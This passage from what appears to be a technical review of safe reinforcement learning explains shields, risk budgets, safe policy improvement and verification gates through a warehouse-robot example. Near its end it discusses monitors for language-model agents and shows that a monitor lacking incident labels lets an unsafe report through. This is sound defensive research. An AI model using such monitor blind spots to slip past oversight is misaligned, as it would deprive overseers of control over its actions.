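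For the warehouse robot, the first monitor would flag a shortcut the robot had never tried, and the third could show whether the robot is likely to finish learning before the next shift. But all three monitors concern reward, so they cannot replace the margin. A robot can estimate its expected reward accurately and follow a nearly optimal policy for earning it, yet still collide on one crossing in a hundred. The prediction of learning time is also least useful after the environment changes, because the monitor can give only a very conservative bound until it has estimated the new transition probabilities. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho tested the monitors only on the patrol example, which has a small, finite set of states, and did not connect them to a safety specification.

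## How can the margin limit what the agent tries?

Exploring a poorly known route can cause the collisions that the margin is meant to prevent. A shield reduces this danger by checking each action before the robot takes it and blocking those that are too risky. Könighofer and colleagues distinguish pre-shields, which give the agent a list of permitted actions at every step, from post-shields, which let the agent choose first and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

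Engineers can write simple shields by hand. In *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues turned rules such as "A must come before B" into monitors that blocked violations and deducted reward for attempting them. In 150 randomly generated grid worlds, the monitors blocked every violation, and the agent learned up to 55% faster. But these rules cover only dangers that engineers foresee. Engineers could also write a rule banning the robot from the shortcut, but they would need another way to determine when it has enough data to lift the ban.

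A classical shield, built from a specification and a model of the environment, permits an action only if the agent can then avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. In a warehouse where a worker might step out at any moment, this would rule out most movement, so a robot there needs a shield that tolerates a limited risk.

### Giving the robot a risk budget

A probabilistic shield tracks the state of the specification, which for the robot means how many crossings it has completed and whether it has collided. For each action, the shield calculates the lowest probability of satisfying the specification if the robot takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. It blocks the action if this probability is too low. In effect, the shield calculates a probability margin for each action.

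Suppose the collision probability is at most 0.004 per crossing in the main corridor and, after some data collection, at most 0.01 on the shortcut. One trip through the shortcut followed by nine through the main corridor succeeds with probability at least 0.99 × 0.996⁹, or about 0.955. That is above 0.95, so the shield permits the shortcut.

If the shield repeats this calculation from scratch before every crossing, always looking ahead to ten new ones, it permits the shortcut every time, and the chance of ten clean crossings is only 0.904. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues has this weakness. To keep the computation manageable, it ignores the risk the agent has already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is general. A standard type of shield blocks an action if it raises the risk too far above that of the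 safest action, but this doesn't limit the total risk.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a violation budget, the probability of failure that the robot may still incur. The budget starts at 0.05. If it is y before a crossing with a worst-case collision probability of c, a clean crossing leaves

new budget = (y − c) / (1 − c)

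The shield permits the crossing only if the new budget covers the safest way of completing the rest.

| Proposed crossing | Budget before | Budget after | Least risk of the remaining crossings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, by the shortcut | 0.0500 | 0.0404 | 0.0354 | Permit |
| Second, by the shortcut | 0.0404 | 0.0307 | 0.0316 | Block |
| Second, by the main corridor | 0.0404 | 0.0366 | 0.0316 | Permit |

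The robot can therefore use the shortcut once in ten crossings. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield satisfies the specification, provided the learned intervals contain the true probabilities. They use Clopper–Pearson intervals, and the shield's guarantee has the same overall confidence level as those intervals.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of the usual kind can both guarantee probabilistic safety and avoid interfering with any safe policy. Suppose a dispatcher sends the robot to the north or south aisle with equal probability. In either aisle it can drive fast, with a 10% collision risk, or slowly, with none. Driving fast in only one aisle gives a total risk of 5%, which is acceptable, but driving fast in both gives 10%, which is not. When the robot tries to drive fast in the north aisle, the shield cannot observe what it would have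 done in the south one. Permitting fast driving in both aisles can therefore let an unsafe policy through, while blocking it in either interferes with a safe one.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues nevertheless prove that their shield can admit every safe policy for the learned model. The results are compatible because their agent also chooses how to divide its budget among the possible outcomes. To drive fast only in the north aisle, a robot can assign a budget of 10% to that aisle and none to the other.

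The shield was tested on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with up to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. It met the required probability in every case where it could be built, while a shield based on point estimates often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the measured probabilities are rough. The samples came from a simulator that allowed any action in any state, which avoids the problem of collecting the data safely.

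### When no action is permitted

A budget shield can exist only if the safest policy has a margin of at least zero. If the main corridor's collision probability could be as high as 0.006, even a robot that always used that corridor would have a worst-case risk of 0.058, above the budget of 0.05, so the shield could not permit any crossing. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had this problem in Pacman, where small samples left the intervals too wide to build a shield.

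The robot could stop until engineers collect more data, if stopping is safe where it stands. Brorholt and colleagues instead keep the agent moving. Their shield normally permits only actions with a worst-case risk of at most 5% over the next 100 steps. If no action meets that limit, the shield permits every action whose worst-case risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available, even if the lowest is 30%.

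Recomputing the shield can restore the normal limit as the intervals narrow. A shield computed in advance needs a risk estimate for every action in every reachable state, which takes a lot of time and storage on a large map. Könighofer and colleagues describe modeling only the next few steps and evaluating the actions between decisions. This method can adapt to a changing situation, but its computation time has no guaranteed limit, so it suits a robot that can safely wait for an answer. Brorholt and colleagues recompute the whole shield at regular intervals as the agent learns.

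Brorholt and colleagues let the agent choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of its steps, so that the shield would not confine it to the first acceptable route it found. Without these random steps, the agent failed to find better routes in two of the five tasks. In a real warehouse, though, the shield would provide no protection during those steps.

The shield made the largest difference in a task that rewarded the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. The final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, about 4% with the adaptive shield, and 4.5% with a shield computed from the true probabilities. The average reward was 30.35 without a shield, 8.27 with the adaptive shield, and 19.86 with the shield computed from the true probabilities. Much of the reward lost with the adaptive shield therefore resulted from not knowing the probabilities.

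Updating the shield more often did not always help. When Brorholt and colleagues recomputed it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 8.3% to 12.9% in the aircraft task and from 4.5% to 9.7% in a task where the agent had to get around a predator. Each new shield changes the available actions, so the agent has to adapt its policy again, and reward sometimes dropped after an update.

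The length of the look-ahead also affected safety. In one task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it could slip into danger at any of 100 steps. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the dangerous road and about 40% of episodes were unsafe, while with 100 steps no episodes were unsafe.

### Discarding models that observations contradict

An older approach uses several complete models instead of intervals around one. In the method of Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, engineers prepare a set of candidate models before the agent starts. Each consists of equations for the environment, a controller that limits the agent's actions, and a formal proof that the controller keeps the system safe if the equations are correct. At every step, the agent does the following:

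1. It discards any model that is inconsistent with the last observed transition.
2. It finds the actions that are safe under every remaining model.
3. It chooses one of them and learns from the result.

Suppose the robot drives at 1 m/s towards a stationary worker and must stop at least half a metre away. Its braking depends on the floor, and the engineers have prepared three models.

| Model | Braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Latest distance to start braking (m) |
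|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wet floor | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Oily floor | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

At first the robot must brake at 1.5 m, the distance that is safe under all three models. If it then slows at 2 m/s², that rules out the wet and oily models, and from then on it can wait until 0.75 m to brake.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the initial set contains an accurate model, every state the agent reaches is safe. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so it stays in the set. At each step, every permitted action is therefore safe under that model, and because the model describes the real environment correctly, the next state is safe too. The method also requires that every state have at least one action that is safe under all remaining models. If the models disagree so much that no such action exists, the agent again has no permitted action.

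The method depends on one of the candidate models being accurate. Suppose the robot can brake at only 0.4 m/s² on the actual floor, less than in any of the models. It starts braking 1.5 m from the worker and needs 1.25 m to stop, so it ends up 0.25 m away. Its observations then contradict all three models, and the algorithm as printed would permit every action because no models remain to check actions against. A practical version would need a separate rule for this case, such as stopping the robot.

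The same model must also remain accurate. If the robot discards the oily-floor model in the morning and somebody spills oil in the afternoon, the method does not restore that model. In one test, where a car crosses an intersection and then meets a pedestrian, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models at the start of each subtask. This helps only if the environment doesn't change during a subtask.

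The agent can relax the limits sooner by favouring actions that distinguish between models. The robot might test its brakes in an empty corridor before it meets anyone. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent eventually rules out the wrong models if, in every state and for each wrong model, there is a safe action that would show the model is wrong. Some models differ only in situations that are dangerous to test, and the agent may never be able to tell those apart.

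The experiment simulated adaptive cruise control, where an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to its controls. Over 1,000 episodes, the method had no crashes and earned more reward than Fulton's earlier method, which crashed 204 times. The candidate set included the true factor, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test what happens when its main assumption fails.

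The method works best when models make firm predictions about what can happen. It cannot distinguish a collision probability of 0.004 from one of 0.01, because a collision is possible under both. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu, Platzer and Laurent, 2025), a successor cited by Brorholt and colleagues, uses a shield that adapts to changes in the environment, but it still needs the equations of the dynamics, with unknown values only for some parameters.

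### Widening a safe region

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, start with a single model and let the agent explore further as its experience grows. They compare this to a trainee helicopter pilot who first hovers just above the ground and lands again, then gradually stays up longer. The agent knows roughly how it moves and can observe which nearby states are unsafe. For each action a in state s, it estimates the risk of leaving the safe states over a limited number of further steps:

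U(s, a) = 1 − Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s′)

Here P is the estimated probability of reaching s′, and u(s′) is the estimated probability of staying safe from there if the agent takes the most dangerous actions available. The agent blocks any action whose risk reaches a chosen limit. In a new state, it may take only the safest action that remains. As it visits the state more often, it may choose from more actions and looks fewer steps ahead, until it checks only the next step.

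| Task | Share of failures without the restrictions | Share of failures with them |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid, 500 episodes | 36.48% | 0% |
| Pacman, 20,000 episodes | 52.69% | 10.77% |

The agent also learned the grid task in 170 episodes instead of 500. But Hasanbeig and colleagues chose the risk limit for that task knowing how slippery the grid was, and they recommend a more conservative value for unknown environments. The method has no guarantee for a finite amount of data. It uses point estimates, which can miss rare dangers, and it looks fewer steps ahead in familiar areas, whether or not they are safe. A robot that had often driven to the entrance of the shortcut would check only the next step, even with a forklift two steps away.

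Other methods use Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a quantity at every point with a range of uncertainty that is narrow near existing data. The agent starts by collecting data in a small region that engineers have certified as safe, then enters neighbouring areas once even the pessimistic end of the range is acceptable there. For example, the robot could measure its stopping distance at 0.5 m/s before trying 0.6 m/s. This works if stopping distance varies smoothly with speed, but measurements on dry concrete are little help in predicting the stopping distance on an oil patch a metre away. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that the guarantees of one such method depend on the prior assumptions of the Gaussian process. The method also needs a known Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that must keep falling for the system to remain stable, and these functions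 are hard to construct.

Newer shields try to handle changes in the dynamics more directly. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) infers hidden properties of the environment while the agent runs. For the robot, these might include the weight of its load. It represents the dynamics as a combination of functions learned beforehand, then uses conformal prediction to block actions whose outcomes are too uncertain or dangerous. In simulations under conditions outside the training range, it had fewer safety violations than other methods and added little computation. However, it needs an existing dataset to learn the functions, and its theory bounds the average rate of safety costs, whereas the warehouse requirement limits the probability of even one collision.

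### A conformal shield for an F-16

Shields can also use robustness in place of a probability margin. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) tested this on a simulated F-16 in which a reinforcement learning agent controlled the throttle. The simulation updated only airspeed and engine power and held the aircraft in straight, level flight. The STL specification required the airspeed to stay close to a target during the last seconds of each one-minute run.

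At each step, a linear formula predicts the next airspeed from the current speed, engine power and throttle. Conformal prediction adds an error range based on flights under normal conditions. The shield repeats the prediction for six steps, or 0.6 seconds, and calculates the lowest robustness for each throttle setting it could reach without changing the throttle too quickly. It uses a setting that keeps this value above zero if there is one, and otherwise the setting with the largest margin.

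Beirami and Islam compared this shield with the agent alone and with a simpler shield that only limited how fast the throttle could change. They ran each version 20 times under four sets of conditions, tightening the specification as they added disturbances.

| Conditions | Permitted speed error and final window | No shield | Simple shield | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5%, 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
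| Mild | 4%, 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 3%, 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong | 2%, 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The strong conditions combined a different aerodynamic model, a throttle limit, sensor noise, delays and a sudden change of target speed. In the last row, the successes out of 20 runs were 12 without a shield (exact 95% confidence interval about 36–81%), 15 with the simple shield, which limits throttle changes (51–91%), and 19 with the conformal shield (75–99.9%). The conformal shield's improvement over no shield is unlikely to be chance, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02. Comparing the two shields gives a p-value of about 0.18, so the experiment doesn't establish that the conformal shield is better than the simple one. Their average robustness was also the same, at 0.017.

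The results are even weaker evidence for the probabilistic guarantee that Beirami and Islam claim. They allow the error range for a single step to be too narrow (a miss) up to 30% of the time, even under normal conditions. If misses were independent at that rate, all six ranges would hold only about 12% of the time. Without independence, the chance of at least one miss can be bounded only by adding the six miss rates, which gives 180% and so guarantees nothing. The strong conditions also changed the aircraft's behaviour while the predictor and its error range stayed the same, so even the 30% limit may not have held.

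The shield may still be useful as a controller that prefers throttle settings with more room for error. However, when the target speed changed under normal conditions, the aircraft took 6.3 seconds to settle with the conformal shield and 2.3 seconds without one. The agent had finished training before the tests began, so the tests don't show whether the error range would hold for a policy that keeps changing.

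## When should a policy update be rejected?

A shield checks one action at a time, but a verifier can also check a whole revised policy before the robot uses it. With safe policy improvement (SPI), the verifier accepts a new policy only if it is no worse than the old one, up to a stated error, under every model consistent with the data. Delgrange identifies SPI as a concrete way to do verification during learning.

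### Comparing two policies under the same model

SPI methods usually judge a policy by its expected return, the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting less. If J(π, M) is the expected return of policy π in model M, the condition for accepting an update is

J(new, M) ≥ J(old, M) − ζ for every plausible model M

where ζ is the permitted error. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, define the plausible models as those close to the estimated one, with more leeway for actions that have fewer observations.

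The rule compares both policies in the same model, so it can settle cases that comparing their separate ranges cannot. Suppose we judge policies by their probability of completing ten crossings without a collision, instead of by return. The old policy always takes the main corridor, where the probability of a collision on each crossing is between 0.001 and 0.004. The new policy takes a side aisle for one crossing, where the probability is between 0.0005 and 0.001. The old policy succeeds with probability 0.961 to 0.990 and the new one with probability 0.964 to 0.991. Although these ranges overlap almost completely, no plausible model makes the side aisle more dangerous than the main corridor. The new policy is therefore at least as safe in every plausible model, and the verifier can accept it.

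Finding the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement is NP-hard, according to earlier work cited by Laroche and colleagues. A safety test can also be so strict that the agent never changes its behaviour. Two of the methods they compared require a new policy to pass a safety test, and no policy passed it in their experiments.

### Keeping the old behaviour where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues avoid a separate test by restricting which policies the agent may choose. Their method, baseline bootstrapping, counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

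In this invented example, the robot has logged 1,000 trips from one junction, and the threshold is 50.

| Route | Trips in the log | Estimated return | Old probability | Ordinary update | With baseline bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 900 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Side aisle | 80 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Shortcut | 20 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

Based on 20 trips, the ordinary update sends the robot through the shortcut every time. Baseline bootstrapping keeps the shortcut at 2% of trips and moves the rest to the side aisle.

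If the shortcut had looked bad, the robot would still have to use it 2% of the time. Laroche and colleagues therefore also tested a variant that may lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes this variant as removing all probability from such actions when they perform worse than the current value estimates. The variant has no safety proof, but it was safer than the proven version in most of the experiments.

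The main test used a 5 × 5 grid where the agent moved in the intended direction 75% of the time. The old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets and measured the average score over the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning from the data improved the policy on average but often produced very bad policies. This sometimes happened even with large datasets, because some actions still appeared only once or twice. With baseline bootstrapping, even the worst runs generally scored higher than the old policy. The exception was the proven version with a low threshold and only ten trajectories of data.

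A planner that maximised the worst-case return did worse than ordinary learning. It kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where there was the most data, instead of moving it towards the goal. This is a more extreme form of the problem that Brorholt and colleagues saw in their aircraft task. Comparing a new policy with the old one avoids this problem, because the old policy at least moves the agent towards the goal.

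Caution limits improvement when the old policy is poor. On randomly generated MDPs with a nearly random old policy, ordinary learning was safe and performed better on small datasets. With a nearly optimal old policy, only baseline bootstrapping still performed well in the worst 1% of runs. The warehouse robot already meets its requirement in the main corridor, so its case is closer to that of the nearly optimal policy.

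The proof gives much weaker support than the experiments. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return falls short of the old one's by no more than

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] √( (2/N) ln(2SA·2^S / δ) ) − estimated improvement

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible return, γ is the discount factor and N is the threshold. For the grid, S is 25, A is 4, V is 1 and γ is 0.95. With a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.01, the first term is about 132, although no return can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 35 million observations. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 10 and 20 because they worked well in tests.

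### Two ways a learned model can mislead an update

A robot that navigates by camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it cannot rely on counting visits to each image. Instead, it uses an encoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a latent state, and learns its world model and policy on those latent states. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends safe policy improvement to such agents and describes two ways an update can go wrong.

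**Rarely visited regions.** In their example, one action eventually leads to a region that gives a reward of 1 per step, and another leads to a region where every action loses reward. The old policy almost never takes the second action, so the model's errors about that region barely affect its average error. The learned model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there, so a planner that relies on it sends the agent into the bad region. The warehouse shortcut is the same kind of case.

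An encoder may give two different situations the same latent state because the old policy does equally well in both. Suppose the agent reaches situation A with probability 0.9 and situation B with probability 0.1, then discovers an action with a reward of 2 in A and, unknown to the agent, −20 in B. A policy on the merged state has to treat both situations alike. If it always takes the new action, its expected reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2, although the action is the best choice in A. A robot could make this mistake at two junctions that look alike on camera if forklifts cross only one of them.

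Delgrange and colleagues reduce both risks by limiting how much an update can change the policy. For every state and every action that the old policy sometimes takes,

2 − C ≤ new probability / old probability ≤ C

where C is a constant between 1 and 2. An action that the old policy never takes must stay at zero. The theorems about model error also require C to be less than 1/γ. With a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is about 1.0101, so a single update can raise an action's probability by at most about 1% of its current value. The shortcut's probability could rise from 2% to 2.02%. It would take at least 320 updates to reach 50%, which gives the robot time to collect data on the route.

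### From prediction errors to a guarantee

The guarantee depends on two measures of the model's error, both averaged over the states and actions that occur under the old policy. The reward loss, L_R, is the average absolute error in predicted rewards. The transition loss, L_P, is the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next latent state. Delgrange and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

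Theorem 2 bounds the gap between the new policy's return in the model and its return in the real environment:

| J(new, real) − J(new, model) | ≤ T (L_R/γ + K L_P) / (1/D − γ)

Here T is the old policy's mean episode length, and D is the largest ratio of new to old action probability. K limits how sharply the model's values can differ between nearby latent states.

The reason for the 1/γ limit appears in the proof. Let E be the average gap between the new policy's real and predicted values, over the states that the old policy visits. The gap at one state comes from the prediction error at this step plus γ times the gap at the next state. Because the data come from the old policy, switching to the new policy's actions can make both parts larger by a factor of up to D:

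E ≤ D (L_R + γ K L_P) + γ D E

If γD is less than 1, this rearranges to E ≤ (L_R + γ K L_P) / (1/D − γ). If γD is 1 or more, the errors can grow faster than discounting shrinks them, and the inequality gives no upper bound on E. The factor T appears because each episode has only one start, so the gap there, where the theorem measures return, could be T times the average gap. The step that restarts the episode adds a factor of 1/γ.

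Theorem 3 applies this bound to both policies and adds the two errors:

J(new, real) − J(old, real) ≥ J(new, model) − J(old, model) − ζ

ζ = T (L_R/γ + K L_P) [ 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ]

If the model predicts an improvement larger than ζ, the new policy is also better in the real environment. A verifier could therefore reject any update whose predicted improvement is smaller. The theorem assumes that the encoder stays fixed during the update.

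### What the bound gives in numbers

With a discount factor of 0.99, a largest ratio of 1.005, a mean episode length of 100, a reward loss of 0.01 and no transition loss, the first factor is 100 × 0.01/0.99, or about 1.01. The terms in square brackets are about 199 and 100, so the error term ζ is about 302.

If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. No predicted improvement can reach 302, so the gate would reject every update, and the bound gives no information about whether an update is safe.

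| Largest ratio of new to old probability | Error term ζ |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 202 |
| 1.005 | 302 |
| 1.009 | 1,036 |
| 1.0101 or more | no bound |

The bound is loose. In the first row, the new policy is identical to the old one and so has the same return, yet the bound allows for a loss of 202. Reducing ζ to 1 at a ratio of 1.005 would require a reward loss of about 0.00003. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 reduces ζ to about 23, but it also reduces the largest possible return to 10, so ζ exceeds any return the policy could achieve.

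Transition errors make the result far worse. In this example, the general-purpose constants that Delgrange and colleagues give for discrete latent states lead to K = 200, so a transition loss of 0.01 would add about 60,000 to ζ.

The verifier also has to estimate the losses from data. Delgrange and colleagues prove a PAC version of the theorem for discrete latent states. Estimating ζ to within 1 at 99% confidence in this example would take roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ transitions, according to the formula in their proof. The theorem shows which quantities an agent should keep small, but a verifier cannot yet use it to approve updates.

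### Results on a maze and 57 Atari games

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. PPO uses clipping, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability ratio outside a chosen range. DeepSPI also puts the model's prediction losses inside the clipped objective, so changes to the encoder are less likely to push the policy outside that range.

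Delgrange and colleagues first tested DeepSPI on a small maze built to cause the merged-state problem. Two branches looked similar, but moving up at the end earned a reward in one and a large penalty in the other. PPO merged the two end cells and learned to move right in both, while DeepSPI kept the cells separate. Their median returns over ten runs were about 4.8 for PPO and 8 for DeepSPI. In this test, the clipping range matched the theorem's limit.

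The larger test covered 57 Atari games, with eight runs per game for each algorithm. To make the games less predictable, the simulator repeated the previous action 30% of the time and began each game with a random delay. DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and DeepMDP, which adds the same prediction losses outside the clipped objective. DeepSPI's transition loss was also lower than DeepMDP's, by 0.14 on average (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), but their reward losses did not differ significantly. Training took about 62 minutes per run, compared with 17 for PPO.

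The Atari experiments do not meet the theorem's condition. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, the condition requires C to be below 1.0101. The clipping range of 0.1 corresponds to C = 1.1, so the permitted change was about ten times too large. Clipping also doesn't strictly enforce the range, and DeepSPI updates the encoder and the policy together, whereas Theorem 3 keeps the encoder fixed. The paper's claim that the algorithm performs well "while retaining theoretical guarantees" therefore does not hold for these runs. The scores are good evidence that the prediction losses help an agent learn, but not that individual updates were safe, since Delgrange and colleagues did not report how often an update made the policy worse.

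Delgrange and colleagues also tried a variant, DreamSPI, which learns the world model from real games but updates the policy only on trajectories generated by that model, eight steps at a time. This is closer to what a verifier would need, because it uses the model's predictions. DreamSPI made progress in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the other algorithms. They attribute this partly to using only fresh data from the current policy. In the later agenda, Delgrange says that practical algorithms that use the world model to act are still missing.

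### A better return can mean more collisions

Even a perfect guarantee about return would not protect the workers. Suppose a crossing takes 60 seconds by the main corridor and 40 seconds by the shortcut, so the robot can make 60 or 90 crossings an hour. Its reward is 1 for each crossing without a collision and −10 for each collision.

| Route | Collision probability | Expected reward per hour | Probability of ten clean crossings |
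|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 0.004 | 57.4 | 0.961 |
| Shortcut | 0.01 | 80.1 | 0.904 |

Switching to the shortcut raises the reward by 40% but breaks the safety requirement. The main corridor would score higher only if the penalty for a collision exceeded the reward for about 44 clean crossings.

One could instead give the robot a reward of 1 for completing ten clean crossings and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, its expected return then equals the probability of meeting the specification. But the theorems of Delgrange and colleagues apply only when the discount factor is below 1, and discounting favours faster routes. If ten crossings take 100 steps by the main corridor and 60 by the shortcut, a discount factor of 0.99 gives returns of about 0.35 for the corridor and 0.49 for the shortcut, so the more dangerous route again has the higher return.

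Even if the score is the right one, comparing a new policy only with the previous one also lets losses accumulate, because each accepted update may lose up to ζ. If ζ is 0.005 in success probability, a policy that starts at 0.961 could fall to 0.946 after three accepted updates. A gate for the specification therefore has to compare each candidate with the fixed requirement of 0.95.

The verifier can use the interval MDP to compute the new policy's probability margin and reject the policy if the margin is negative. This check reuses existing data and puts nobody at risk, but it cannot detect dangers missing from the model, whereas trials of the new policy can.

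### Testing the new policy on fresh trials

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) tests a learned controller by running it from N randomly chosen starting points and recording the lowest robustness. With confidence of at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the controller will do no worse than that from at least a 1 − ε share of all starting points.

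The earlier calculation for clean records also applies to whole trials. If fewer than 95% of starts do at least as well as the worst trial, then all N trials missed the worst 5% of outcomes, which happens with probability at most 0.95ᴺ. For N = 90 this is just under 1%, so 90 fresh trials give 99% confidence that at least 95% of starts do at least as well as the worst trial. The calculation does not use a world model and works for any STL formula.

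For the warehouse, one trial is a run of ten crossings. If the robot never came closer than 0.6 m to a worker in 90 runs, we can be 99% confident that at least 95% of runs will keep at least that distance. If any run included a collision, the theorem still holds but isn't useful, because it guarantees only that most runs do no worse than a collision.

Krasowski and colleagues use this test at two stages. They start with a controller known to be safe, add random disturbances to its commands, and enlarge the disturbances for as long as the controller keeps passing. They then train a reinforcement learning agent to reach the goal faster by choosing its own adjustments within the same range, and test the trained agent. The second stage is necessary because the agent does not behave like random noise, and in their experiment it came to choose mainly adjustments near the edge of the permitted range.

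The task was to drive a small robot to a goal while turning away from a moving obstacle in a prescribed direction. Fifty trials without a violation gave 92.3% confidence in the 95% claim. Krasowski and colleagues set the score to −1 for any violation and otherwise measured how far and how fast the robot travelled towards the goal. The worst trial scored 0.276 for the original controller and 0.221 for the trained agent, but these values do not measure how close the robot came to a violation. The experiment shows that the procedure is practical, but there was little improvement to protect on this task. The average score over 200 trials rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, with standard deviations above 0.3, so the difference could easily be chance.

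### What a sampling gate costs

Ninety clean runs of ten crossings amount to the 900-crossing trial described earlier, so this gate also rejects many policies that meet the requirement.

| True probability of ten clean crossings | Chance of passing 90 runs |
|---|---|
| 0.904 (shortcut) | 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 1% |
| 0.961 (main corridor) | 2.7% |
| 0.99 | 40% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

Allowing one failure in 130 runs gives the same protection against unsafe policies and raises the chance of accepting a policy that meets the specification with probability 0.99 from 40% to 63%. Engineers have to choose the rule before they see any results.

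The trials must also resemble actual use. Krasowski and colleagues assume independent starting points, all equally likely, and behaviour that doesn't change over time. If the robot usually starts from the busiest loading bay, trials spread evenly over the building will make it look safer than it is. The policy has to stay frozen during the trials, and if an agent keeps submitting candidates until one passes, the test has to correct for the repeated checks.

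Testing after every small update is impractical. At 90 runs each, the 320 updates that would bring the shortcut to 50% would need 28,800 runs. It makes more sense for the agent to train a candidate in the background while the robot keeps its current policy. The verifier can first compute the candidate's margin on the existing model and reject clear failures at no risk. Candidates that pass can move to simulated trials and then to supervised ones, which stop at the first collision or intervention if the rule allows no failures.

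Rejecting a candidate keeps the old policy in use, which is safe only while the old policy still meets the requirement. After the second shift starts, the main corridor's success probability is 0.923. A candidate with a success probability of 0.94 fails the 0.95 test, but rejecting it would keep the more dangerous policy in use. If the robot cannot stop, the comparison from safe policy improvement is the better rule. Under that rule, the candidate replaces the old policy if it is at least as safe under every plausible model, and the search continues for one that meets the requirement.

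## Does this work for agents built on language models?

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose its actions, which are usually calls to tools such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Suppose the warehouse uses one to read suppliers' emails, change orders and pay invoices, and it must never pay an unapproved invoice. This requirement is no harder to state in temporal logic than "no collision ever happens". But the monitor now receives text and tool calls instead of distances, so it usually has no signal from which to calculate robustness. That leaves the probability margin, which needs a model with a manageable number of states.

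*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) separates the agent from its environment, as in the robot's case. An engineer supplies the MDP of a small task, such as crossing a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid. The tool turns each state into a prompt for the language model, converts the reply into an action, and adds only the states that action can lead to to the model it is building. A model checker then computes the exact probability of a violation. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same reply.

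Nobody has such an MDP for a mailbox. Engineers can instead learn a model from records of the agent at work, but that model describes the agent's behavior as well as its environment. The robot could change its route and still use its old data on how often workers step into the corridor, but when somebody changes the paperwork agent's prompt or language model, the learned probabilities may no longer apply.

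### Turning text and tool calls into predicates

Engineers keep the model small by reducing each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no predicates. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three predicates are enough: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. These give at most eight states. Each further predicate doubles the maximum, so engineers also rule out impossible combinations.

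The model leaves out everything about the run that the monitor doesn't record. If the paperwork agent's monitor records "approved" but not which invoice was approved, approval for one invoice will appear to cover the payment of another. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives an exact condition for avoiding this. The observations are sufficient if any two histories that produce the same observations require the same answer. If two such histories require different answers, any monitor limited to those observations will be wrong about at least one of them. In one of the paper's tests, an agent could send a report about an incident only after somebody had approved that incident. The monitors blocked all six unsafe reports when the observations included incident labels, but without the labels one unsafe report went through because a different incident had been approved.

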